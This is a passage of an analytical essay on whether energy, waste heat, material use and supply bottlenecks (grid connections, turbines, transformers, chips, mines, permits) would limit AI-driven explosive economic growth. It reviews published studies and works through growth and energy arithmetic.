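The planetary-boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009, measures how far people have pushed the Earth from the stable conditions of the past 10,000 years or so. It covers nine processes, including climate change, species loss, deforestation, freshwater use, and nitrogen and phosphorus pollution. Each has a boundary in physical units, such as 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. A 2023 assessment found that people had crossed six of the nine. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of serious environmental change but doesn't itself stop production, so world output has kept growing. No fixed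 relationship links output to tonnes of nitrogen or hectares of forest, so the framework doesn't imply a maximum growth rate. A growth model could still use the boundaries as constraints if governments enforced them.

### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Burning fuel or splitting atoms releases heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel, and the Earth has to warm slightly to radiate it into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) estimates this heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat is negligible today outside large cities.

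It would not stay negligible if energy use kept growing. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its average surface temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C). Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so

warming = 288 · [(1 + Q / 238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is waste heat in watts per square metre.

| Energy use (today = 1) | Waste heat (W/m²) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
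|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 0.1°C | 101 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.7% | 1.2°C | 203 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 17% | 11°C | 304 | 26 |
| 5,950 | 238 | 100% | 54°C | 382 | 33 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that 12°C of warming would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. Thirty percent growth in energy use would bring the world close to that level within a generation.

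The formula probably underestimates the warming because it holds the atmosphere fixed. Warmer air contains more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, which DICE assumes will eventually warm the Earth by 3°C. Multiplying energy use by 100 would add about as much heat, so 3°C is a better estimate than 1.2°C. The oceans would delay part of the warming by decades, so a fast-growing economy could commit the Earth to dangerous warming before most of it occurred.

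GATE caps computing at 1 percent of the energy that the Earth radiates, or about 2.4 watts per square metre. If that energy came from nuclear power, it would heat the planet nearly as much as today's added greenhouse gases do, but GATE does not include any damage from this heat.

#### Solar, nuclear and space

A fission plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each unit of electricity adds three units of new heat, two at the plant and one where people use the electricity. A fusion plant that drove steam turbines would be similar. Wind and water power add almost no heat, because they use energy that was already moving through the air and rivers.

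Solar panels mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, so they add heat only if they are darker than what they cover. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case of perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels, the extra heat is 30 percent of the energy collected. Real panels add proportionally more over bright ground. A panel that turns 20 percent of sunlight into electricity and reflects 10 percent, on desert that reflected 30 percent, adds about one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. That is a third of the heat from nuclear power per unit of electricity, and over dark ground or water the extra heat falls to about zero. But solar power on Earth would reach the land limit long before energy use rose a thousandfold.

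Collecting sunlight in space and beaming it to Earth would avoid the land limit but not the heat limit, because the beamed energy would add to normal sunlight. To avoid both limits, industry would have to use the energy in space as well. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that machines are hard to cool in space because heat can leave only as radiation. A flat radiator at room temperature sheds a little over 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need a radiator of more than a square kilometre. Computing suits such a move better than most industries because its product is information, which has no mass, whereas steel made in space for use on Earth would have to be brought down.

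### Nachtrieb and Smith's countdown

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when growing energy demand would meet a series of physical limits. Their method needs only one equation:

years until the limit = k / r

where r is the growth rate of demand and k is the natural logarithm of how many times demand can multiply first. They start from world energy use of 633 exajoules a year. Waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water when k is about 10, or when energy use is some 22,000 times today's. That takes 1,000 years at 1 percent growth and 67 years at 15 percent, the recent growth rate that they report for AI. At 15 percent, demand would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth after 61 years. Fusion fuel from the oceans, which holds over 20 million times as much energy as all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, would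 last about 147 years.

The arithmetic is a good illustration of how little a huge resource helps against exponential growth, but it is a much weaker forecast, because demand in the calculation grows at a constant rate whatever happens. In reality, heat would damage the economy long before the oceans boiled, and scarce energy would become expensive. Nachtrieb and Smith list factors that could slow demand growth, such as electricity prices and better efficiency, but model none of them. In their calculation, the energy payback time of new power stations doesn't limit how fast supply can grow either. World3, the 1972 model behind *The Limits to Growth*, at least let pollution and scarcity slow growth.

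The 67-year estimate also applies AI's growth rate to all energy use from the first year. The paper puts AI's share at only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, although Kim and colleagues report the same figure for all data centres. If only AI's energy use grew by 15 percent a year, reaching the boiling limit would take a little over a century, and growth would have to continue at that rate until AI used about ten million times as much energy as it does now. Smith works for the space company Blue Origin, and the paper calls solar collection in space "the obvious next step". It would be the next step only if demand kept growing regardless of cost.

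### The first ten years of a boom

Ten years of 30 percent growth would multiply output by 14. If energy use rose in proportion and all of it came from fuel or nuclear power, waste heat would reach about 0.55 watts per square metre, a fifth of the heat that added greenhouse gases trap now. Climate damage would also be too small to stop this growth. Under the DICE formula, the additional 0.9°C of warming would reduce output by about 1 percent, or roughly two weeks of growth. Even if each degree reduced output by 22 percent, the highest of these estimates, the loss would be less than a year's growth, though warming could do terrible harm to poor and hot countries.

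Climate policy could have a much larger effect. The world can emit roughly another 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming is more likely than not to pass 2°C. A boom that kept using fossil fuels in today's proportions would emit that much in under eight years. Governments trying to keep warming below 2°C would have to insist on clean energy almost from the start, and the supply of clean power would then limit growth. In Binder's calculations, giving up fossil fuels lowers the maximum growth rate by roughly 40 percent. Disputes over water and sites could delay individual projects just as early. Solar farms supplying all the energy for an economy 14 times today's size would need at least 14 million square kilometres, nearly as much land as all the world's cropland.

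Waste heat and land area would eventually limit how much energy an economy on Earth can use. Nuclear power could supply roughly 100 times today's total energy use if the eventual warming from its waste heat were kept to about 3°C. Solar farms would run out of habitable land at 50 to 100 times today's total. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would reach these levels in 15 to 18 years. After that, output could grow only if the economy produced more value from each unit of energy.

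## Whether output can grow faster than energy and material use

The world economy produces a little more value from each unit of energy nearly every year. To grow by 10 or 30 percent a year, it would have to raise that efficiency many times faster than it ever has, or use enormous amounts of new energy.

### Energy intensity and decoupling

Energy intensity is energy use divided by output. *Economic Growth Limits*, a chapter adapted from a textbook by the physicist Thomas Murphy, puts annual world energy use at about 4.5 × 10^20 joules and output at about $90 trillion, or about 5 megajoules per dollar. Decoupling is relative when energy or material use grows more slowly than output, and absolute when that use falls while output grows.

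Since energy use equals output multiplied by intensity,

1 + growth of energy use = (1 + growth of output) · (1 + change in intensity)

The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that world output grew by 3.1 percent that year and energy demand by 1.3 percent. These figures imply that energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, fell by about 1.7 percent. Growth in energy use that is slower than growth in output is called relative decoupling. With the same output growth, energy use would have fallen only if intensity had dropped by more than 3 percent.

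| Output growth per year | Energy growth if intensity falls 2% a year | Energy growth if intensity falls 4% a year | Fall in intensity that keeps energy use constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9% | −1.1% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 5.6% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 27% | 25% | 23% |

Energy use per unit of output fell by roughly 2 percent a year worldwide in the 2010s, and governments at the 2023 climate summit set a goal of 4 percent. At normal rates of economic growth, total energy use would rise with a 2 percent annual decline and fall with a 4 percent one. If output grew 30 percent a year, energy use would rise steeply either way, reaching 11 times today's level after ten years with the 2 percent decline and 9 times with the 4 percent decline.

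### The record so far

The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026) reports that world energy intensity has fallen by around 30 percent in 25 years, which works out at 1.4 percent a year. *Energy Efficiency*, by the World Bank energy programme ESMAP, shows that the pace has varied, with annual declines of 1.2 percent from 1990 to 2010, 2.2 percent from 2010 to 2015 and 1.4 percent from 2015 to 2023.

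China explains much of the recent slowdown. Its energy intensity fell by nearly 4 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 but by only 0.6 percent a year over the next five years, before the pace recovered to more than 3 percent in 2025. The IEA attributes the slow years partly to bad weather and partly to a shift towards industry and exports. An AI boom that built factories would also shift the economy towards industry.

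Some of the world's improvement in output per unit of energy comes from changes in how people produce electricity. A coal plant burns about three units of energy in coal to produce one unit of electricity, while energy statistics count a unit of solar electricity as one unit of energy. Replacing the coal plant with solar panels therefore cuts measured energy use by about two thirds, although customers get the same electricity. This does save fuel, but a coal plant can be replaced only once.

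*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use, and emissions* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) screened 8,455 articles and reviewed the 835 relevant ones, excluding projections. It found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases but not for useful exergy, which is roughly the heat, light and motion that energy users get. Countries had decoupled output from primary energy, meaning energy before conversion, largely by converting it more efficiently.

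This is a warning about the long run, because energy conversion can't improve forever. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, as Murphy points out in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Near those limits, energy intensity can keep falling only if people get more value from the same heat, light and motion. Haberl and his co-authors found little sign of that, but they reviewed studies published by mid-2019, too early to show any effect from recent AI.

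#### Counting the materials in imports

A country can appear to decouple its output from material use by closing its steel mills and importing steel. The material footprint corrects for this by counting the raw materials extracted anywhere in the world to supply a country's consumers, investors and government. It includes the ore and fuel used to make the country's imports and excludes those used to make its exports.

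Earlier studies of material footprints had found at best relative decoupling, in which material use grows more slowly than output. In *Evaluating decoupling Evidence* (2026), Requena-i-Mora and Brockington used newer data for 105 countries from 1970 to 2022 and identified 25 whose footprints appeared to fall as output grew. But across all 105 countries, material use rose with income, and rose faster at higher incomes. They also extended the data for Britain back to 1875 and concluded that its recent decoupling was a temporary fluctuation.

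Requena-i-Mora and Brockington mainly ask whether rich countries' material use is sustainable. *Decoupling for ecological sustainability*, a review of 179 articles, likewise looks for decoupling that is global, absolute, fast enough and long enough. Both standards are stricter than a growth forecast requires. For a forecast of 30 percent growth, there only has to be enough energy and materials to supply that growth, so relative decoupling, in which resource use grows more slowly than output, would make the growth easier to achieve.

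Even the pessimistic evidence shows considerable relative decoupling. An earlier study that Requena-i-Mora and Brockington cite found that Spain's material footprint rose from 3.4 tonnes per person in 1861 to 13.4 tonnes in 2019. That is a fourfold increase, while Spanish incomes rose much more.

They also cite a 2024 study by Alonso-Fernández and Regueiro-Ferreira, which found that high-income countries reduced their material use only in periods of low growth. This is unsurprising, because if material intensity falls by 2 percent a year, an economy growing by 1 percent uses less material each year, while one growing by 3 percent uses more. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing by 30 percent, and the fast-growing economies it covers did not decouple faster.

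### Rebound effects

More efficient equipment makes energy services such as lighting cheaper, so people use more of them, which economists call a rebound effect. Suppose lamps become twice as efficient. If people used the same amount of light, energy use for lighting would fall from 100 units to 50. If cheaper light leads them to use 25 percent more, it falls only to 62.5. The rebound is 25 percent because the extra use cancels a quarter of the expected saving. If people use more than twice as much light, energy use rises.

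Estimates of the rebound effect for household uses such as heating and driving are mostly between 10 and 30 percent. Estimates for whole economies often exceed 50 percent but are much less certain because they must include everything people do with the money they save. Lighting has had an enormous rebound over the long run. An LED gives about 300 times as much light per unit of energy as a candle, yet the world uses far more energy for lighting than it did when people relied on candles.

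Forecasters can easily count rebound twice. Historical figures for energy intensity compare actual energy use with output, so they already include rebound. A forecaster who extends that trend should not subtract rebound again, but one who starts from the efficiency of new chips or motors has to subtract it. Rebound is also partly growth, since people who light more rooms with the same electricity get more output from it.

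### Murphy's argument that growth must stop

Murphy argues that output can't keep growing for long once energy use stops growing. He made an early version of the argument on his blog, Do the Math, in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011). In the 2022 version, he supposes that energy and material use have stopped growing, that half of the economy still depends on physical resources, and that total output keeps growing by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. Physical goods then fall to 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. *Economic Growth Limits* translates this into working time. Someone who now works 1,000 hours a year to pay for food, heating, transport and manufactured goods would need to work only six minutes a year for them after four centuries.

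Murphy finds this absurd. People can't live without food and energy, and in his scenario nobody can produce more of them. If they became almost free, one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that their share of the economy must eventually stop falling, and that output must then stop growing too. The textbook version suggests a minimum share of about 10 percent.

If physical goods started at 50 percent of output, their share would reach that minimum once output had grown fivefold. This takes about 70 years at 2.3 percent annual growth but six years at 30 percent. If Murphy is right, explosive growth would have to end within a decade of the energy supply levelling off.

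But his calculation confuses quantities with prices. At constant prices, a fixed quantity of energy must become a shrinking share of a growing total. Energy's price could rise as fast as incomes, though, and its share of spending would then never fall. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, energy always accounts for 5 percent of costs, its quantity never changes, and output grows without limit. A minimum share for energy is therefore not enough to stop growth.

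Scarce energy could still cap output, as it does when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Murphy may well be right that growth would end, but energy would be extremely expensive by then rather than almost free.

### Growth in quality

Economists who expect growth to continue reply that output measures value, and value can rise without more material. A better medicine can weigh the same as a worse one, a better program can run on the same computer, and a better design can make a building more useful with the same amount of concrete. Nobody knows of a physical limit on how much people could value such improvements.

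Some of the usual examples of growth that needs little energy are poor ones. *Economic Growth Limits* describes a collector who pays $1 million for a painting, a sale that takes almost no energy and may not even require moving the painting. But when an existing painting is sold, GDP includes only the dealer's fee, so an economy can't grow by trading the same paintings at higher prices.

Medicine and software are much better examples, and they counter the claim that growth without more energy is impossible in principle. They don't show how fast quality can improve or how much of the improvement GDP would record.

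### When prices collapse

A hypothetical economy spends $50 on physical goods and $50 on AI services. The next year, AI services are ten times as plentiful and each unit costs a tenth as much, while the quantity and price of physical goods stay the same. People still spend $50 on each.

At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $550, or 5.5-fold. At the new prices, last year's AI services would have cost only $5, so output rises from $55 to $100, or 1.8-fold. Both results are correct for the prices used. The United States uses a geometric average of the two, which gives 3.2-fold, and its statisticians update the prices every year.

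With regular updates, growth in GDP is approximately

growth of GDP = sum of (share of spending · growth in quantity)

GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. AI services that double in a year add about 50 percentage points to growth if they receive half of all spending, but only about 2 points if they receive 2 percent. When a product's price falls faster than people increase their use of it, its share of spending shrinks, and it contributes less to GDP growth even as it improves. This happened to computers as chips improved 50 million-fold. A free service has a weight of zero. If a free chatbot replaces a $200 letter from a lawyer, GDP can even fall at first, although the client is better off.

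The way GDP is measured therefore weakens both positions. Murphy's shrinking share comes from holding prices fixed while quantities change enormously, and national accounts don't do this. But unlimited improvement in software or advice would not necessarily produce unlimited growth in GDP. For GDP to grow by 30 percent a year without much more energy, people would have to keep spending heavily on services that were improving extremely fast, instead of shifting their spending to housing, food, energy and human care. If their spending did shift, AI could still bring very large benefits that hardly appear in GDP, but a forecast of 30 percent GDP growth would be wrong.

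### The thermodynamics of AI

In *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, published on technosphere.blog, the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath argues more directly against AI-driven explosive growth. He starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's discovery that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, which ends up as heat. He argues that real computers can't reach this minimum even in theory, and that large language models are especially wasteful. AI might design more efficient computers, but he thinks that no computer could calculate the best design, and that people would use AI more if it became more efficient.

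Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as Landauer's minimum. Current AI chips use somewhat less than 10^−12 joules per arithmetic operation, more than 100 million times as much. Each operation erases many bits, and no practical machine will get close to the minimum, so the real room for improvement is much smaller than that ratio, though probably still large. Engineers also don't need to find the best possible design to improve on current chips, since they have improved chips for decades without it.

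The minimum energy an operation needs doesn't limit what the operation is worth. The same amount of computing could produce a joke or a cancer drug. Herrmann-Pillath shows that computing will always need energy, but he gives no figures for working out how fast an economy that uses it could grow. He also gives no figures to support his claim about rebound, and in the simulations by Kim and colleagues, buyers' sensitivity to the price of computing made little difference to electricity use.

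His point about products is stronger. He expects faster growth to shorten product cycles, with new phones coming out more and more often, which would increase mining and waste. This depends on what people buy. Material use rises sharply if they replace their phones every six months, but hardly changes if the phones they already own get better software.

### Services or factories

In a hypothetical economy, people spend half their money on cognitive services, such as advice, software and design, and half on physical goods. A dollar's worth of services initially takes 1 megajoule of energy and a dollar's worth of goods takes 9, for an average of 5. These numbers are illustrative. If output grows by 30 percent a year in one half and 2 percent in the other, and people keep dividing their spending equally, GDP grows by about 15 percent a year and is four times as large after ten years. Over that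 decade, energy use rises 2.5-fold if services are the fast-growing half and more than 12-fold if goods are.

AI could push an economy in either direction. AI that replaced office workers would mostly increase the supply of services, and the extra energy would go mainly to data centres. But this kind of growth is probably fairly limited. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth, because people would still need physical work. Growth is much faster in the example above only because it assumes that people keep spending half their money on services as services become cheap.

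The models with the strongest case for explosive growth get around this limit with robots that do physical work, but this brings back the need for energy and materials. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction and machinery make up a much larger share of output than today. Both use a lot of steel, cement and other materials, so the energy needed per dollar of output could rise for years, even if every factory became more efficient.

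Energy use has grown faster than output before. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2026) reports that output per kilowatt-hour in England and Wales fell from about $0.21 before industrialisation to $0.11 in the early phase of the industrial revolution, so each dollar of output needed nearly twice as much energy. Output per kilowatt-hour then recovered only to about $0.13. Electrification and microelectronics did not cause a similar fall.

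Contucci and his co-authors attribute the difference to how well scientists understood each technology when it came into use. Engineers built steam engines before physicists understood them well, whereas the theory of electricity came before power grids. They think AI is more like steam, because companies are deploying it before anyone has a good theory of how it works. They describe one future in which energy use temporarily grows faster than output and another in which pressure for sustainability delays AI until it is more efficient. They don't estimate how likely either future is or how large its effects would be.

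One country's industrialisation is weak evidence for this theory. England also had unusually abundant coal, so firms had little reason to save it, and its economy was moving from farms and workshops to factories. Those two conditions explain the figures at least as well as the state of physics does, and the move to factories is the more relevant of the two to a robot boom.

In advanced economies, output per unit of energy has risen almost linearly for about 40 years, according to Contucci and colleagues. The yearly gain in dollars per kilowatt-hour has been roughly constant, so the percentage gain has shrunk over time. Explosive growth with little extra energy would require percentage gains more than ten times the world's recent 1 to 2 percent a year, during a construction boom of the kind that has tended to increase energy use per unit of output. Forecasters who extend the recent trend could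 therefore underestimate how much energy the first years of a robot boom would take.

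## How quickly power, chips and factories are being added now

AI companies are already spending enough on data centres to test how fast physical industries can expand in response. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $755 billion for 2026.

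The five companies' spending rose by 69 percent in 2025. The IEA reports that data centres' electricity use rose by 17 percent that year, and by 50 percent in those that specialise in AI. Spending grew faster than electricity use partly because companies pay for a site before it draws power, and partly because prices rose.

### Data centres' share of world electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was 1.7 percent of the world total, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives as 28,600. Earlier in 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and in its November outlook it raised this to roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects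 the world to use 33,600 terawatt-hours that year, so data centres' share would be about 3 percent.

Doubling data centres' electricity use in five years means growth of about 15 percent a year, but from a small base. World electricity use is growing by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year, or 3.6 percent, and data centres account for roughly a tenth of that increase. If the world economy grew by 30 percent a year and electricity use kept pace, the world would need another 8,600 terawatt-hours in the first year, nearly eight times what it now adds.

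Although investment has boomed, the IEA has kept its main projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025. It says shortages of equipment and grid connections have made faster growth less likely.

### Queues and building times

A long wait for equipment can come from a backlog of orders rather than slow manufacturing. Suppose a factory finishes 100 turbines a year, each takes a year to build, and 400 orders are ahead of a new customer. The customer waits five years, four of them in the queue. A second factory of the same size would cut the time in the queue to two years, but each turbine would still take a year to build.

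Binder therefore counts only the building time as a construction lag. How quickly the queue shrinks depends on how long new factories take to build and whether anyone wants to build them. A customer can pay to move up the queue, but that only moves another customer back.

#### Grid connections

More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres are waiting to connect to grids worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. US power projects that started up in 2023 had typically applied to connect nearly five years earlier, and much of that time was spent in the queue. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. Spending can shorten the wait if a data centre buys batteries or generators and agrees to use less from the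 grid at busy times, but it helps much less where the grid needs a new long-distance line.

#### Transformers and gas turbines

*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's research, gives lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. Horton (2026), who worked on energy policy for the British government, reports in *AI is going to run out of power* waits of five years or more for high-voltage transformers, which manufacturers make to order.

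Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025, but manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they remember the last boom. US companies added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, then demand collapsed, and the transformer maker ABB closed plants and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. Customers could shorten the wait for equipment by paying in advance for new factories, so that manufacturers no longer carried the risk, but the factories would still take time to build.

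Some developers avoid the grid by generating their own power. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), counts 47 gigawatts of gas projects proposed or in development at US data centres. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at about a fifth of such projects. Gas projects like these need the same scarce turbines, and they need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand.

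#### Chip packaging and memory

AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory on a shared base. TSMC, the main supplier, set out to double its packaging capacity in 2025. High-end memory has a lead time of one to two years, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that memory prices have climbed. Higher prices pay for new plants, but memory supply grows little until they open.

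The supply of chips has still grown faster than anything else on this list. The capacity of the largest AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, equivalent to more than doubling each year.

#### Mines

Data centres use too little of the world's metal to have tested the mining industry much. World copper output hardly grew in 2025. Higher prices can speed up the expansion of existing mines, but they do much less to speed up new ones, which have 17-year lead times.

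#### Permits and local opposition

By Kauf's count, developers are building 19 of the 21 large US sites for AI within 65 kilometres of a city of 100,000 or more, so many residents have reason to object. In 2026 New York state imposed a moratorium on new data centres, and two members of Congress proposed a national one for sites above 20 megawatts. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes protests over water in Johor, Malaysia. Developers can offer to pay for grid upgrades or use less water, but while a legal ban is in force they can only build elsewhere.

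### The fastest expansions on record

| Expansion | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft production | 1940–1944 | 65% |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres | 2025 | 50% |
| Solar panels installed worldwide each year | 2020–2024 | 44% |
| US output in wartime | 1941–1943 | 17–19% |
| Chinese electricity generation | 2000–2010 | 12% |
| World electricity use | 2025 | 3% |

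Output of single products has grown by 40 to 65 percent a year, while whole economies and power systems have grown far more slowly. A small industry can grow quickly by drawing machines, workers and energy from the rest of the economy, as American aircraft makers did when they took over car factories in the Second World War. The war economy also began with about one worker in seven unemployed. National output growth fell to about 8 percent in 1944, once idle workers and factories were in use.

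Solar manufacturing is the most encouraging case for rapid growth in energy. Factories can already make about twice as many panels as customers install, so grids and demand now limit solar's growth more than production does. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar generation will rise by more than 600 terawatt-hours a year, though forecasters have often underestimated solar power. If that yearly increase itself grew by 40 percent a year, it would reach 8,600 terawatt-hours, or 30 percent of the world's present electricity use, in about eight years.

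China's electricity supply is growing more slowly than its generating capacity. In 2024, capacity grew by 14.6 percent, but electricity use grew by only 6.8 percent. One reason is that a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear capacity.

In 2019, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 working days by its own count, or about eight months, and delivered the first cars within a year of breaking ground. xAI says it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. These times show that construction can be very quick when permits are ready and money is plentiful. But Tesla bought its presses and robots from existing suppliers, and xAI used chips made by others and dozens of portable gas turbines. Nobody could have built a hundred such sites at once without first expanding the factories that make this equipment.

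### What the build-out has done to output

Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the data-centre boom had raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres and their equipment was by then 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to investment but not to US output. The estimated gain rises to about 0.6 percent when it includes the extra spending encouraged by higher share prices.

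The estimate comes from the Federal Reserve's main economic model, which Furman warns in *What If?* tends to show small responses. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, put the effect at about 0.5 percent as early as the second quarter of 2025, though they also count software and research. The effect appears much larger in an earlier calculation by Furman. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reports his finding that the economy would hardly have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. Removing that investment from the total without also removing the imports it paid for exaggerates its effect.

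Furman's figures also suggest that the US is shifting building capacity to data centres and power more than it is adding capacity. Adjusted for costs, other non-residential construction fell by 13 percent in a year, and factory construction fell by 22 percent. Some of that fall probably has other causes, such as the end of a subsidised wave of factory building. But higher interest rates, which Furman expects when a boom hits an economy already at full employment, would produce the same pattern.

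Furman's estimate covers only the effect of spending. Any gain from using AI would appear in productivity, where Carollo and colleagues find small effects so far. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that excludes gains from working people and machines harder. That measure rose by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

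### What investors seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from investment to the productivity gain that would justify it. They assume that companies invest only what pays, and that the capital AI firms want rises in proportion to AI's productivity. The five companies had about $620 billion of capital before the boom, and a quarter of it wears out each year. To reach m times as much capital in the first year and maintain it for three more, they must spend

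total investment = 620 · (m − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 · m)

in billions of dollars. Their actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7. AI made up about 3 percent of output before the boom, so a 2.7-fold increase would add about 5 percent to GDP by 2030.

The paper's larger figures depend on further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give such a jump a 50 percent chance in 2029 and again in 2030, a probability they chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. With one more jump the gain is 20 percent, and with two it is 58 percent, or just under 7 percent a year over seven years. Only the 5 percent figure comes from the investment data, and it also depends on executives being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies may be overbuilding, as telephone companies did with optical fibre in the 1990s.

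The paper's model has no limit on electricity, and the paper leaves manufacturing delays and power supply to later research. With two more jumps, companies would want $12.8 trillion of AI capital, which the paper converts to about 1,020 gigawatts at $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Running continuously, that equipment would use 8,900 terawatt-hours a year, nine times the IEA's projection for all data centres in 2030.

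Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates a much higher cost of $41 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the same money would buy about 310 gigawatts, which would still use nearly three times as much electricity as the IEA projects. The 58 percent gain is therefore very unlikely by 2030, even if the technology is ready by then.

### Will power stop AI's expansion by 2030?

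Horton begins with a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. At the same pace, they would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, more electricity than all American customers now buy. She argues that unless companies invest much more in energy now, AI's growth will slow, whether or not anyone chooses to slow it. She cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of US campuses planned for 2026 was under construction.

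Others reply that power is a modest part of AI's cost, so companies can pay more for it. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures support the point that power is a modest part of the cost. About two thirds of the $41 billion is computing equipment, which costs nearly $7 billion a year if it lasts four years. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, using a gigawatt all year costs $0.7 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by less than a tenth, while leaving the equipment idle for a year would waste nearly $7 billion. The owner would therefore pay several times the normal price to get power sooner.

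This is a good argument about a single company but a weaker one about the whole industry. When every company offers more for the same turbines, the price rises before the supply does. Solar panels and batteries are quick to make, and Horton accepts that they could power 100-megawatt sites. But sites ten times larger need high-voltage transformers whatever their power source.

Power is more likely to slow AI's expansion than to halt it by 2030. Even with the present bottlenecks, the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. That is growth of about 25 percent a year, half the 2025 rate. Computing can grow faster than electricity use because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. However, AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

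Projections vary much more after 2030. The IEA thinks growth could be faster than it projects if investment relieves the shortages. Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario has 183 gigawatts of new US capacity by 2032, at an average cost of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. Greenstein (2026) notes in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* that a later draft lowered the cost to 3.2 percent, and considers half of that plausible.

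### If machines did the building

All this construction depends on human electricians, engineers and planners, so its pace is weak evidence of how fast robots could build. Automation would relieve some present shortages. Workers still wind much of a large transformer by hand, for example, so robots that could do this would let existing factories produce more. AI could also prepare permit applications and design substations faster. But concrete would still need time to set, and officials or neighbours could still block a project.

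The present boom is better evidence about the first few years after automation, when robots would have to start with the factories people had already built. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity supply at first grows by about 17 percent a year, almost five times as fast as the world's supply is growing now and noticeably faster than China's grew in its best decade.

Data centres use less than 2 percent of the world's electricity today, so they can outbid other customers for power and equipment. Industries could not all do this if every one of them tried to grow by 30 percent a year, and the extra supply would have to come from new factories. The number built by the time automation arrives will depend partly on turbine and transformer makers, which are still wary of building too many.

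## How forecasts with and without physical limits have fared

The data-centre boom is only a few years old, so it is weak evidence about forecasts that reach decades ahead. But people have made such forecasts for more than two centuries, and many are now old enough to compare with what happened. Some centred on a scarce resource, and others ignored resources entirely.

### How to test a long-run forecast

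A hindcast gives a model only the data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016) hindcast the costs of 53 technologies using a very simple model, which assumes that each technology's cost keeps falling at its own past average rate. They checked thousands of forecasts made from many different starting years. The errors grew with the time horizon in a regular way, so Farmer and Lafond could work out how wide a range to put around new forecasts, including one for solar panels.

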